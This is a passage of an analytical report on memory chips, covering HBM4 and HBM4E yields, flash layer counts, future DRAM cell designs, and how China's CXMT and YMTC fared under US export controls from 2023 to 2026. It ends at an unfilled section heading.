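HBM4 has 2,048 data lines per stack, twice as many as earlier generations. Samsung runs each line at 11.7 gigabits per second, so one stack delivers 2,995 GB/s (2,048 × 11.7 ÷ 8), about two and a half times as much as HBM3E. HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, will run each line at up to 16 gigabits per second, or about 4,100 GB/s per stack.

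The makers chose different DRAM nodes for HBM4 and different processes for its base die. The Korea Herald's *Nvidia-qualified chip marks pivotal step in Samsung's push* compares the base dies. Micron (2026) confirms the DRAM nodes for both of its products. TrendForce is the source for SK hynix's HBM4E details, and The Investor gives the dates of the Korean makers' HBM4E samples.

| Maker | HBM4 DRAM | HBM4 base die | HBM4 volume shipments | HBM4E DRAM | HBM4E samples | HBM4E volume production |
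|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1c | 4 nm logic | From February 2026 | 1c | May 2026 | – |
| SK hynix | 1b | TSMC logic, reportedly 14 nm | 2026 | 1c | June 2026 | Planned for 2027 |
| Micron | 1β | Its own DRAM process | From March 2026 | 1γ | – | Planned for 2027 |

SK hynix and Micron could keep the older node because HBM4 uses 24 Gb dies, as HBM3E does, and both companies had already fitted such dies into the standard footprint. For SK hynix, keeping 1b and its established moulded-underfill process reduced the risk of production problems. Samsung had fallen behind in HBM3E and wanted a faster product, so it used a newer DRAM node and a 4 nm base die. This meant bringing an immature DRAM process and a new stack into production at the same time.

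The higher speed of HBM4E makes a newer node more attractive to every maker. Going from 11.7 to 16 gigabits per second raises the transfer rate by 37%, and power would rise by the same percentage if energy per bit stayed the same. Micron's 20% power saving in DDR5 would reduce that increase to about 9% if it carried over to HBM.

Samsung's 1c process had yield problems during development, but by early 2026 over 80% of its 1c dies were good, according to *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026). The same article put Samsung's HBM4 yield at about 70% in July. In August, *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%* (Wang, 2026) reported a further improvement. These figures are all unofficial.

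It is also unclear whether the HBM4 yield includes faulty dies found before stacking. If it covers only finished 12-high stacks, a yield of 70% corresponds to 97.1% per bond and 80% to 98.2%. In that case, if the yields of DRAM dies and stacks are both 80%, only 64% of the dies Samsung makes end up in working stacks. Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%*, reports "reliability yields" for HBM4E from internal tests. These are not comparable with yields in volume production.

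Despite Samsung's early start, SK hynix still led in HBM4 volume in September 2026 with its older DRAM. Samsung could overtake it in 2027, partly by making more 1c DRAM, according to *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Micron also used an older node, and S&P Global reports that its HBM4 output was growing about twice as fast as its 12-high HBM3E output had. By October, Micron had agreed on the terms for most of its 2027 HBM supply.

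Customers may also change their orders. NVIDIA has been reconsidering the memory for its planned Rubin Ultra accelerator, and Samsung and SK hynix aim to begin volume shipments of 8-high HBM4 to NVIDIA in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026). An 8-high stack has a third less capacity than a 12-high stack but the same number of data lines, so it can deliver the same bandwidth.

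If a maker's yield is 98.2% per bond, 86% of its 8-high stacks and 80% of its 12-high stacks would work. It could therefore make about 108 working 8-high stacks or 67 working 12-high stacks from 1,000 good dies. When DRAM is scarce, NVIDIA could use 8-high stacks to supply about 60% more accelerators with the same number of stacks each, as long as customers accept 24 GB per stack instead of 36 GB.

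### Flash above 232 layers

The flash table includes both chips in volume production and chips that makers have only sampled, presented or announced. "Company" in the last column means the maker's own announcement.

| Maker | Layers | Stage | Date | Bit density (Gb/mm²) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 286 | Shipped in volume | April 2024 | 28.5 (QLC, conference design) | Company |
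| SK hynix | 321 | Shipped in volume | From November 2024 | about 20 (estimate) | Company |
| Micron | 276 (G9) | Shipped in volume | July 2024 | – | Company |
| Kioxia, SanDisk | 218 | Shipped in volume | 2024 | about 18 | Company |
| Kioxia, SanDisk | 332 | Sampled | – | over 29 | Tom's Hardware |
| Samsung | over 400 | Presented | 2025 | 28 | Tom's Hardware |
| Micron | over 400 (G11) | Announced | Second half of 2027 | – | TechSpot, EconoTimes |

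Samsung's density figure of 28.5 is for four bits per cell, equivalent to about 21 at three bits per cell. The estimate for SK hynix scales up the density of its 238-layer chip in proportion to the number of layers. Micron's G11 date comes from EconoTimes and the layer count from TechSpot's *Micron's 2027 roadmap* (2026), and both probably refer to the same chip. By June 2026, Micron was also making a fast server drive with G9 in high volume.

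Taller stacks require more decks or better etching. The next table is based on a layer pitch of 45 nm and holes 100 nm wide. Actual holes would be somewhat deeper.

| Layers | Stack height (µm) | Aspect ratio per deck, two decks | Aspect ratio per deck, three decks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 232 | 10.4 | 52 | 35 |
| 286 | 12.9 | 64 | 43 |
| 321 | 14.4 | 72 | 48 |
| 400 | 18.0 | 90 | 60 |

The practical limit of a single etch in 2023 was an aspect ratio of about 70. Samsung stayed within that limit by building its 286-layer chip with two decks. SK hynix used three decks for 321 layers, which made each etch much easier but added a second joint. The company used low-stress materials to keep the wafer from bending, and it used a system that corrects the alignment between decks.

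Makers can etch deeper at lower temperatures instead of adding decks. The cryogenic process that Tokyo Electron announced in 2023 can etch 10 µm deep, enough for half of a 400-layer stack. A maker with such machines could therefore build 400 layers in two decks instead of the three or more it would otherwise need.

Thinner layers also make the gates harder to fill with metal. Tungsten needs a barrier film because the gas that deposits it contains fluorine, which can damage the surrounding oxide. In a gate space 20 nm high, a barrier of 3 nm each at the top and bottom leaves 14 nm for tungsten, or 70% of the height. In a 15 nm space, it leaves only 9 nm, or 60%. Having less tungsten sharply raises the resistance of the gate, which in flash is also the wordline, so signals take longer to cross the chip.

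Molybdenum doesn't need the barrier, and its resistance rises less in very thin films. However, the usual starting material is a solid that has to be heated into a vapour, so flash makers need new deposition machines. Lam Research launched a production machine for molybdenum in February 2025, and Micron was among its first users. These machines match the American control-list entry for metal deposition with a heated source, so a Chinese plant could not simply buy them.

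Kioxia and SanDisk adopted hybrid bonding at 218 layers, six years after YMTC announced its version. Hybrid bonding keeps the circuits away from the heat of building the stack, which matters more as makers add decks. Samsung chose it for its design with over 400 layers and reportedly licensed YMTC patents for it. Samsung's design sends data at 5.6 gigabits per second on each connection, more than twice as fast as YMTC's 232-layer chip.

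### Why Kioxia uses fewer layers

Kioxia and SanDisk's 332-layer chip is denser than Samsung's design with over 400 layers because it fits more cells into each layer. Its density works out to 0.087 Gb/mm² per layer, compared with at most 0.070 for Samsung's. At Samsung's density per layer, the chip would need about 415 layers to reach its 29 Gb/mm².

Packing the holes more closely avoids the costs of a taller stack but leaves less room for error when the maker prints and etches them. Kioxia and SanDisk also removed rows of unused holes by redesigning the select gates, which had needed a gap between groups of cells. Western Digital, which then owned SanDisk, argued in 2024 that adding layers was bringing smaller cost reductions and requiring more investment.

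Kioxia also decided not to use its tallest stack in every product. One of its newer product lines uses hybrid bonding to join an older cell design to faster circuits, so customers can buy a fast 512 Gb chip without paying for over 300 layers. Only makers that build cells and circuits on separate wafers can do this.

### 1d and High-NA EUV

The next DRAM node, 1d, is another shrink of the current cell. Samsung reportedly aimed to finish developing it in September 2026 and to start preparing for mass production in December. SK hynix was about six months behind. Samsung plans to use 1d in HBM5E, which it expects around 2030, while Micron's roadmap lists HBM6 for the same year. An HBM stack can therefore use DRAM from a node several years older than the newest one.

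If the active strips shrink by another 10% at 1d, their half-pitch will be about 9.5 nm. That is below the limit for one standard EUV exposure and within the 9 to 10 nm range where quadruple patterning with DUV reaches its limit. High-NA EUV scanners use the same 13.5 nm light with a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, which lowers the theoretical limit to 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.55 = 6.1 nm. One High-NA exposure could therefore replace a long series of spacer steps.

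SK hynix aims to use High-NA EUV scanners in DRAM mass production by 2028, according to Choi's *SK hynix* (2026). TrendForce reports that Samsung has similar plans, and Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap* lists High-NA among Micron's plans. Of all the planned changes to memory production, this one would increase dependence on EUV the most, since ASML is the only supplier of these scanners. A maker without EUV, such as CXMT, would have no equivalent for the finest layers.

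### 4F² cells with vertical transistors

DRAM makers can also increase density by changing the cell layout. A 4F² cell stands the transistor on end, which lets it fill the sites that today's 6F² layout leaves empty. The bitline runs underneath, a thin pillar of semiconductor rises from it, the wordline surrounds the pillar as a gate, and the capacitor sits on top. At the same half-pitch, this cell needs a third less area than an ideal 6F² cell.

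Samsung is furthest along with its 10a node, which it plans to move to mass-production lines in 2028. In 2025, SK hynix presented its own 4F² design, which it calls a vertical gate.

The main technical obstacle is the floating body. In an ordinary transistor, the silicon under the gate connects to the rest of the wafer, so stray positive charge can drain away. A pillar on a bitline has no such connection, so charge builds up and makes the transistor leak, which empties the capacitor sooner. Some designers want to replace silicon with indium gallium zinc oxide, a semiconductor that leaks far less. But hydrogen from other manufacturing steps can change its properties, and good electrical contacts to it are harder to make.

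Placing the bitline under the transistor is also difficult. Metal put there at the start would have to survive the heat of the later steps. A maker can instead build the transistors first, bond the wafer to another one, turn the pair over and add the bitlines from the back. The bonding must distort the wafer very little, because the bitlines have to line up with pillars only 20 to 30 nm apart.

A 4F² cell could reduce dependence on EUV. To match the 1,230 nm² cell of Samsung's 1b, it would need a half-pitch of √(1,230 ÷ 4) = 17.5 nm. DUV with quadruple patterning can easily print that, and double patterning comes close. A 4F² grid also has no empty sites, so two sets of spacer lines crossing at right angles could define the pillars without the difficult cuts that current cells need. Samsung plans to use a smaller half-pitch, however, so its own need for EUV may not fall. The benefit would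 be greater for a company that cannot buy EUV scanners and will accept a density similar to 1b's. The American limit on cell area would still apply to this layout.

### 3D DRAM

3D DRAM would go further by stacking layers of cells, as in flash, but the capacitor is the obstacle. The one in Samsung's 1x chip is about 1,200 nm long. If a similar capacitor lay on its side, with another 200 nm for the transistor and contacts and a width of 60 nm, the cell would take up 84,000 nm², 68 times the area of a 1b cell. The chip would need almost 70 layers to match 1b's density. A better insulator or a thicker capacitor would reduce this number, but thicker capacitors also make the stack taller.

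Each layer of 3D DRAM needs high-quality silicon for its transistors, whereas flash can use polysilicon. One method is to grow alternating crystals of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch away the silicon-germanium. The atoms in silicon-germanium are slightly farther apart than those in silicon, so strain builds up as the stack grows and can cause defects. Researchers at imec and Ghent University grew 120 pairs of layers on a 300 mm wafer in 2025. That is enough in principle, but growing the layers is much easier than building a working transistor and capacitor in each one. In 2024, SK hynix reported a 56% yield for a five-layer test chip.

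Volume production of 3D DRAM is therefore unlikely before the early 2030s. If it succeeds, 3D DRAM would reduce dependence on EUV more than any other planned step. DUV double patterning can make cells 60 nm apart, as in the example above. The maker would depend instead on machines that deposit and etch tall stacks and coat long, narrow capacitors from the side. BIS already requires a licence to send machines for such coatings anywhere in China.

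Flash makers already work this way, and none of their planned steps needs EUV to make the cells. Wafer bonding, which the December 2024 controls did not cover, may become as important in DRAM as it is in flash if makers build 4F² cells from both sides of the wafer.

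## CXMT and YMTC under the controls, 2023 to 2026

China's two large memory makers both grew quickly under the American controls. CXMT's share of global DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. YMTC was making more than 10% of the world's flash by the spring, according to an industry source in Liang and Li's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*. But CXMT was only starting to make HBM at the end of 2026, and YMTC still needed foreign machines.

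### CXMT's finances and products

CXMT applied to list its shares in Shanghai at the end of 2025. Its prospectus shows revenue of 32.1 billion yuan for the first nine months of that year, almost double that of the same period in 2024 (Liang and Li). The company wanted to raise 29.5 billion yuan for production lines and better technology. The bank sponsoring the sale named Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Lenovo and Xiaomi among CXMT's customers, according to Nikkei Asia's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. Trading began on 27 July 2026, and by the end of that week the company was worth about $523 billion (Ang, 2026, *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready*).

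According to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production*, CXMT's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 269 billion yuan, more than eight times the figure for a year earlier. Most of the increase came from a worldwide rise in memory prices. Even if CXMT had doubled the number of bits it sold, its average price per bit would have had to more than quadruple to produce that revenue.

High prices also make differences in production cost harder to see in gross margins. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) gives CXMT a gross margin of 87.6% for the second quarter, compared with 83.2% at SK hynix. CXMT's chips could still cost more to make. Its production costs were only 12.4% of revenue, so if they were 25% higher per bit than a rival's, its margin would be 2.5 percentage points lower at the same prices.

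Phone memory brought in about two thirds of CXMT's main revenue in the first half of 2026, and DDR chips for computers and servers brought in most of the rest. In August the company said it was sending customers samples of LPDDR6, the newest standard for phone memory, and preparing for mass production. TrendForce cites a Reuters report that mass production had already begun, for a folding phone from Xiaomi. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, publicly congratulated CXMT on reaching mass production. These accounts could both be true if CXMT's half-year report described a slightly earlier position, or if the company was making a small volume for one phone. CXMT has not published LPDDR6 volumes or yields.

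LPDDR6 is a standard for how a memory chip connects to the processor, not a manufacturing node, so a maker can be early with LPDDR6 and still have larger cells than its rivals. SK hynix makes its LPDDR6 on the 1c node.

### From 16 nm to G5

The best independent evidence on CXMT's process is still the 16 nm DDR5 chip that TechInsights opened in early 2025. CXMT made it on what it calls its fourth-generation (G4) platform. The chip's cell area of about 2,000 nm² matches that of the leading makers' 1z chips from 2019 and 2020.

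On 20 September 2026, CXMT announced that its next platform, G5, was in mass production. Zhang and Tao (2026), in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*, give the half-pitch of its active strips as 11.95 nm, or a pitch of 23.9 nm. The pitch is 23.5 nm in Samsung's 1b and 24 nm in Micron's 1β. CXMT vice-president Luo Xiaodong called the process "on par with the most advanced mass-produced nodes in the industry", according to China Daily's *CXMT mass-producing G5 DRAM as new 24Gb chips reach flagship phones* (2026). That is fair if G5 is compared with the fifth generation, but by September all three leading makers were shipping the sixth, whose active strips should have a pitch of about 21 nm.

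CXMT did not announce a cell area, but the pitch allows an estimate. Choe gives an active pitch of 29.8 nm for CXMT's earlier chip. If every dimension shrank in proportion, the G5 cell measures:

2,000 × (23.9 ÷ 29.8)² ≈ 1,290 nm²

This cell area is between Samsung's 1,230 nm² and Micron's 1,330 nm² for the fifth generation, and about half the American limit of 2,600 nm². Cells of that size would fit 55% more bits into the same area. CXMT claims at least 50% more dies per wafer than with G4. China Daily says this counts dies of equal capacity before testing. The company's figures are therefore consistent with each other but still need outside confirmation. A teardown firm could check them, since the new 24 Gb chips are already in Chinese phones.

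The next table shows when CXMT and the first of the leading makers reached each DRAM generation. CXMT's 17 nm process is matched to 1y by its name, and its other processes by name or measured dimensions.

| CXMT process | Date | Closest leading generation | First leading maker | Approximate lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 nm | September 2019 | 1x | Samsung, April 2016 | 3.4 |
| 17 nm | From the second quarter of 2022 | 1y | Samsung, late 2017 | 4.5 |
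| 16 nm (G4) | Teardown in early 2025 | 1z | Micron, August 2019 | 5.5 |
| G5 | September 2026 | 1b, 1β | Micron, November 2022 (samples) | 3.8 |

The lag for G4 is somewhat overstated because CXMT must have begun production before the teardown. The lag for G5 is also overstated because Micron's date is for samples. Even allowing for this, CXMT fell further behind until about 2025, then recovered some of the lost time by going directly from the equivalent of 1z to that of 1b. It was already falling behind before October 2022, so the controls cannot explain the whole delay.

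### What DUV costs CXMT

CXMT has no EUV scanners. Like Micron through 1β, it uses quadruple patterning with DUV and accepts the extra processing steps and masks.

The capacitors in CXMT's G5 have an aspect ratio of 45. The American control on capacitor etchers starts at a ratio of 30 for openings under 40 nm, so CXMT needs etchers that exceed the limit. It may have bought them before its plants came under the rules, obtained them from a country with different rules, or found a Chinese supplier.

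A height-to-width ratio of 45 is modest for such a small cell. A capacitor pillar 24 nm wide would be about 1,080 nm tall. The earlier estimate was that a 1b cell would need a 1,500 nm pillar to hold as much charge as Samsung's 1x cell, even with the insulator's equivalent thickness halved. CXMT may store less charge in each cell, or it may use a wider pillar or a better insulator.

G5 also has high-k metal gates in its surrounding circuits, eight years after Samsung first used them in graphics memory. CXMT says the gates helped reduce the "height" of part of the chip to 6,762 nm. This is probably a distance across the chip's surface, since a capacitor with the stated ratio would be much shorter.

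The lack of EUV explains only part of CXMT's density disadvantage. Its G4 die uses 67 mm² for 16 Gb, while SK hynix's 1b DDR5 uses about 38 mm². Micron nearly matched Samsung's density at the fifth generation without EUV, so most of the difference must come from the age of CXMT's process and from its design. Cells cover about 51% of the G4 die, compared with 58% of Samsung's 1b die. If cells covered 58% of the G4 die, it would shrink to about 59 mm² with no change to the cell.

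CXMT's G5 considerably narrows the gap with the leading makers. Fitting 50% more bits in the same area would bring its density to about 0.36 Gb/mm². CXMT would then need 17 to 22% more silicon per bit than the leading makers' fifth generation, and over 50% more than estimated for their sixth.

These differences are in area and don't include yield. If CXMT needs 20% more silicon per bit, and we assume for illustration that 70% of its dies work compared with 80% at a rival, it would need 37% more silicon per working bit.

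Before the G5 announcement, Rolf Bulk, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, estimated that CXMT was two to three generations behind its rivals and that its cost per bit was 20 to 30% higher, according to Ang. That cost gap is smaller than the difference in silicon per bit between G4 and 1b, which is about 75%. Both figures can be right if CXMT's wafers are much cheaper to process, or if Bulk compared CXMT's cost with the average for its rivals' output, much of which still comes from older nodes.

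The lack of EUV is likely to hinder CXMT more after G5 than before, because sixth-generation strips are close to the limit of quadruple patterning. CXMT could accept lower yields or change to a 4F² cell. EconoTimes lists CXMT and Samsung among the companies developing such cells.

### Forecasts of capacity

In 2022, TrendForce expected CXMT to struggle to equip the second phase of its Hefei site. By the end of 2026, CXMT had three main plants in Hefei and Beijing, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month, according to EconoTimes. *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) reports that Nomura, a Japanese bank, put the company's total at about 350,000 wafers a month, up from 280,000 a year earlier. Citrini Research also forecast 350,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*.

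The table gives DRAM capacity in thousands of wafer starts per month. All figures come from Citrini except the lower 2030 figure for CXMT, which comes from Nomura.

| Maker | End of 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 350 | 600 or 950 |
| YMTC and its affiliate XMC | 50 | 200 |
| SwaySure | – | 140 |
| Fujian Jinhua | – | 120 |
| Micron | 375 | – |
| SK hynix | 590 | 1,180 |
| Samsung | 720 | 1,140–1,450 |

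CXMT would have to grow by about 14% a year to reach Nomura's figure and 28% a year to reach Citrini's. It grew by 25% in 2026. Nikkei Asia's sources expect CXMT's new plants in Shanghai to start production in 2027 and to have two or three times the capacity of the Hefei site.

Citrini also reports that the Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share its technology with the three smaller makers. One of them is Jinhua, whose plant lost its foreign suppliers in 2018. Its first new phase, for 60,000 wafers a month, was due to receive machines by the end of 2026.

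Immersion scanners are the main obstacle to these plans. ASML, Canon and Nikon cannot raise output quickly, and a bill in the US Congress would further restrict sales to Chinese memory makers. Citrini expects SMEE, a Shanghai company, to begin volume production of immersion scanners in late 2026 or early 2027, and the toolmaker SiCarrier to follow in 2028. But Tom's Hardware notes that neither company has delivered a commercial immersion scanner, and expects no significant DRAM output from Chinese scanners before the early 2030s.

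Wafer capacity overstates CXMT's position in the market. Citrini puts CXMT at 17% of the combined capacity of the four largest makers, yet it took only 10% of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter. Part of the gap arises because the capacity figure is for the end of the year. Fewer bits per wafer and the lack of HBM sales probably account for much of the rest. Yole Group, a consultancy cited by Nikkei Asia, puts CXMT's share of capacity lower, at 11.1%, rising to 13.9% in 2027.

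### How far CXMT has got with HBM

Reports on Chinese HBM often use "production" for very different stages of output. CXMT first planned HBM2 for early 2025. Trade publications then reported HBM3 samples in late 2025, with volume production to follow in 2026. But on 25 November 2026, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. Completion of CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM was also delayed from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year.

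On 31 August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Alibaba's chip business T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors and might use it in products in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called the small-scale manufacturing risk production, which is consistent with customers still testing the memory.

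Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported the first yield figures on 28 October. Two unnamed people put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. One of them expected limited production within two months. The August report had said small-scale production was already under way, so the earlier output was probably trial runs and samples.

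Two banks published estimates in early December. The table traces each claim to its origin.

| Date in 2026 | Claim about HBM3E | Yield | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Small quantities, customers testing | – | The Information |
| 28 October | Limited production within two months | 20–30% | Reuters |
| 3 December | – | About 25% after final test | Nomura |
| 5 December | Mass production since November | About 40% | Morgan Stanley |
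| 7 December | Limited production | 20–30% | EconoTimes |

EconoTimes gives the current yield as 20 to 30% without naming a source. The range and the comparison with SK hynix match those in the October report, so this is probably the older figure repeated.

Morgan Stanley's claim of mass production is compatible with Downing's statement that no Chinese HBM existed in volume. A maker that starts production for customers in November can still have little to deliver by the end of the month, because HBM takes months of wafer processing, stacking and testing. The Shanghai plant was also unfinished. "Limited production" describes CXMT's position in early December more accurately, and volume production was still planned for 2027.

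The banks' yield estimates may also measure different things. If Morgan Stanley's 40% referred to stacks before the final test, and 62% of those passed it, the final yield would be about 25%, matching Nomura's estimate. 林's account of Morgan Stanley's report doesn't specify the stage. The estimates could also conflict, since both rely on industry contacts.

Lower yields raise CXMT's cost per working stack. At a yield of 40%, it needs 1.75 times as much silicon per working stack as a maker at 70%, assuming dies of the same size. At 25%, it needs 2.8 times as much. If every failure in a stack of eight DRAM dies came from bonding, yields of 25, 40 and 70% would correspond to success rates of 84, 89 and 96% per bond, so a fairly small improvement in each bond could raise the yield substantially. Morgan Stanley gives CXMT's yield target for the second quarter of 2027 as 50 to 70%.

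Morgan Stanley also says that Samsung and SK hynix had yields below 40% when they started making HBM3E in 2024. 장 traces a figure of 10 to 20% to the Chinese outlet Kuaikeji, which cites earlier reports. Neither Korean company publishes its HBM3E yields. The figure is hard to believe for SK hynix, which was already the main supplier of HBM and had years of experience with its bonding method.

Yield also depends on the specification a stack has to meet. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 in tests. CXMT had sent out two versions, one with changes to improve yield.

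The DRAM node may be part of the problem. At the third generation, SK hynix's DDR4 was 1.85 times as dense as its HBM die. If the same ratio applies to CXMT, a 110 mm² die would hold about 14 Gb on G4 and 21 Gb on G5. HBM3E normally uses 24 Gb dies, so CXMT would need something close to G5, a process it announced only in September, or would have to accept less capacity. If it chose G5, it was developing a new node and a difficult stack at the same time, as Samsung did for HBM4.

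According to Reuters' sources, CXMT decided to make HBM to meet the needs of Chinese chip designers, who were paying several times the normal price for foreign HBM through unofficial channels. Immediate profit is unlikely to be the motive, given CXMT's low yields and the margins on ordinary DRAM. CXMT's HBM will still be expensive, and Morgan Stanley expects Chinese HBM3E to be used in fewer than a fifth of the AI chips that China ships in 2027.

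According to Downing, Huawei ships its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer. China may therefore have some HBM output beyond CXMT's, but Huawei's shipments alone do not show that a second Chinese company is producing HBM in volume.

### YMTC's layers and market share

YMTC was selling a 232-layer chip when it went on the Entity List in December 2022. Its next chip has 294 gates, and Choe's figure of 267 active layers is more plausible than the 232 in Tom's Hardware. The older chip's channel holes are 12.4 µm deep and its layer pitch is 48 nm, which leaves room for about 258 gates, or 26 more than it has active layers. If the newer chip also has 26 extra gates, it has about 268 active layers.

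YMTC's layer count rose 15% from 232. In roughly the same period, Micron went from 232 to 276 layers (19%), Samsung from 236 to 286 (21%) and SK hynix from 238 to 321 (35%). YMTC added layers more slowly than these rivals, but its layer count stayed within its rivals' range, above Kioxia's 218.

According to *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026), YMTC's mix of flash products was more advanced than SK hynix's by August 2026, and YMTC was nearing SK hynix in revenue share. A company's mix can be more advanced than a rival's even if the rival makes the chip with the most layers, because the mix depends on how many older chips each company still makes.

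YMTC's revenue exceeded 20 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Liang and Li's source. As with CXMT, rising prices account for part of the increase. Yole's estimates of wafer capacity, which are less sensitive to prices, give YMTC about 12% of the industry's flash capacity in 2025 and 15% by 2028. Nomura expects 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and cites a target of 500,000 for 2031. To pay for expansion, YMTC's parent company began preparing a share listing in May 2026, as Liu (2026) reports in *Inside YMTC's IPO plans*.

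Nikkei Asia's sources say YMTC has largely overcome the controls by finding ways to make memory with less advanced machines. One way is to split the stack into more decks. With 294 gates at a pitch of 45 nm and holes 100 nm wide, the holes in each deck would have an aspect ratio of 66 with two decks, 44 with three and 26 with five. Only the last is below the American limit of 30 for deep etchers. Five decks would be expensive, so YMTC probably still uses some etchers that exceed the limit, including ones it bought before the controls.

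Samsung has reportedly licensed YMTC's hybrid-bonding patents, and 林 cites Korean media reports that SK hynix has done so too, for flash with 300 to 400 layers. The Chinese government has drafted export controls on this technology. The licences are good evidence that YMTC's design was ahead of its time, but they are of little use for judging the effect of the US controls, because YMTC announced its hybrid-bonding design, Xtacking, in 2018, before those controls began.

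### YMTC starts making DRAM

YMTC is also moving into DRAM. It began developing its own chips more than two years before Nikkei Asia's report, and sources say the first products are ready for manufacture. The company plans to use half of its third Wuhan plant for DRAM and to make HBM with a Chinese packaging company. Liang and Li report that a single YMTC plant could process 100,000 wafers a month, so half a plant would match Citrini's figure of 50,000. However, Citrini counts that capacity in 2026, while Nikkei Asia puts the start of production in 2027.

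YMTC has useful experience in bonding wafers and etching deep holes, but much less in printing fine cells and building DRAM capacitors. Making DRAM may still be a sensible use of its factory space during a shortage, and a second large Chinese producer would make the country's HBM supply less dependent on CXMT.

### Which machines are still foreign

YMTC plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth plant from Chinese suppliers, a much higher share than in its existing plants, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). It matters whether the 70% refers to the number of machines or to spending, because scanners are so expensive that a plant could buy most of its machines in China and still spend a large part of its budget abroad.

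Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest in etching, deposition and cleaning. AMEC, the best-known Chinese maker of etchers, had shipped more than 6,800 chambers across all its etchers by the end of 2025, according to Liang and Li. Lam Research has more than 7,500 chambers in production for deep etching alone. AMEC has volume orders for a machine that fills contact holes with tungsten. Chinese companies also sell polishing materials and wafer carriers to memory plants.

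Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, notes that advanced flash still depends on foreign machines. YMTC hasn't published a list of them, but the steps in its process indicate where the dependence is likely to be greatest:

- **Immersion scanners.** YMTC needs them for its bitlines. An unnamed Chinese company has begun making such a scanner, according to a July 2026 report that Ang cites, but a first machine is far from a dependable supply.
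- **The deepest etching.** AMEC's sales show that Chinese plants use its machines widely. They don't show whether those machines cut the channel holes in YMTC's tallest chips.
- **Inspection and measurement.** YMTC relied on KLA before 2022. Jingce Electronic, a Chinese supplier of test equipment, reported higher chip-related orders in 2025, but replacing KLA at the most demanding steps is a different matter.

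Chinese plants are buying more at home because of shortages as well as the controls. Foreign suppliers such as Shin-Etsu Chemical and Entegris could not keep up with orders in 2026, and one Chinese supplier told Liang and Li that customers were "pushing" it almost daily. Buyers that cannot get foreign goods in time have a reason to try local products, even when the foreign goods need no licence.

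### Did the controls delay them?

The case that the controls caused delay is strongest for HBM and for the use of chipmaking equipment. SK hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in March 2024, and CXMT followed about two years and eight months later, at low yields. YMTC lost its American service engineers and its order from Apple, then had to redesign its production around equipment it could still obtain. CXMT's costs per bit remain higher than its rivals', and it must make each new chip without EUV lithography.

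Some of this would have happened without the controls. CXMT was behind before October 2022, and the Dutch government had already kept EUV out of China. CXMT began developing HBM3E only around 2024, when Chinese designers could still import HBM legally. The export limit of December 2024 made foreign stacks scarce and gave those designers a strong reason to test CXMT's. The limit may have reduced the number of accelerators China could build in the short term while speeding up Chinese HBM development.

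The growth of both companies is equally poor evidence that the controls failed, because the companies expanded during an extraordinary shortage, with state support and customers who could not find enough memory elsewhere. Barbora Valockova, a researcher in Singapore, made this point to Ang, calling the market "distorted by AI demand, supply shortages and state-backed industrial policy". Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore was more optimistic, expecting capital and government support to let the Chinese companies expand much faster than their foreign rivals.

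Nanya, a small Taiwanese DRAM maker, offers a rough comparison. It could buy from American toolmakers throughout this period, yet around 2024 it was shipping only its second 10 nm-class generation, when CXMT was close to selling a chip comparable to the third. Access to machines was not enough to keep a small DRAM maker near the leading edge. But Nanya had far less capital to spend than CXMT, so the comparison cannot show how quickly CXMT would have advanced with both capital and unrestricted access.

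An estimate of the controls' effect needs a figure for what the two companies would have produced without them. Several kinds of evidence, most of them held by the companies and their suppliers, would help:

- **Orders.** Records of the machines CXMT and YMTC had ordered or planned to order by October 2022, and of what suppliers later cancelled or delivered, would show how much capacity the controls removed or postponed.
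- **Output by node.** Working bits per wafer, before and after each rule, would separate the effect of the controls from that of prices and new buildings. Revenue and wafer starts cannot do this.
- **Machine performance.** Yields from Chinese and foreign machines on the same process step would show what each substitution costs, and whether that cost is falling.
- **Local purchasing plans.** China was already supporting its toolmakers before 2022. The shares of Chinese machines that CXMT and YMTC had planned at that time would indicate how much of the later growth the controls caused.

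## The memory shortage and the dispute over rules, 2025 and 2026

Memory makers cut output and investment during a slump in 2022 and 2023, so they had little spare capacity when AI companies began ordering much more memory. DRAM and flash prices started to rise sharply in late 2025. The shortage made it more damaging to restrict any large memory plant, including those that Samsung and SK hynix own in China. It also gave American electronics companies a reason to buy from CXMT and YMTC.

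### How AI orders caused the shortage

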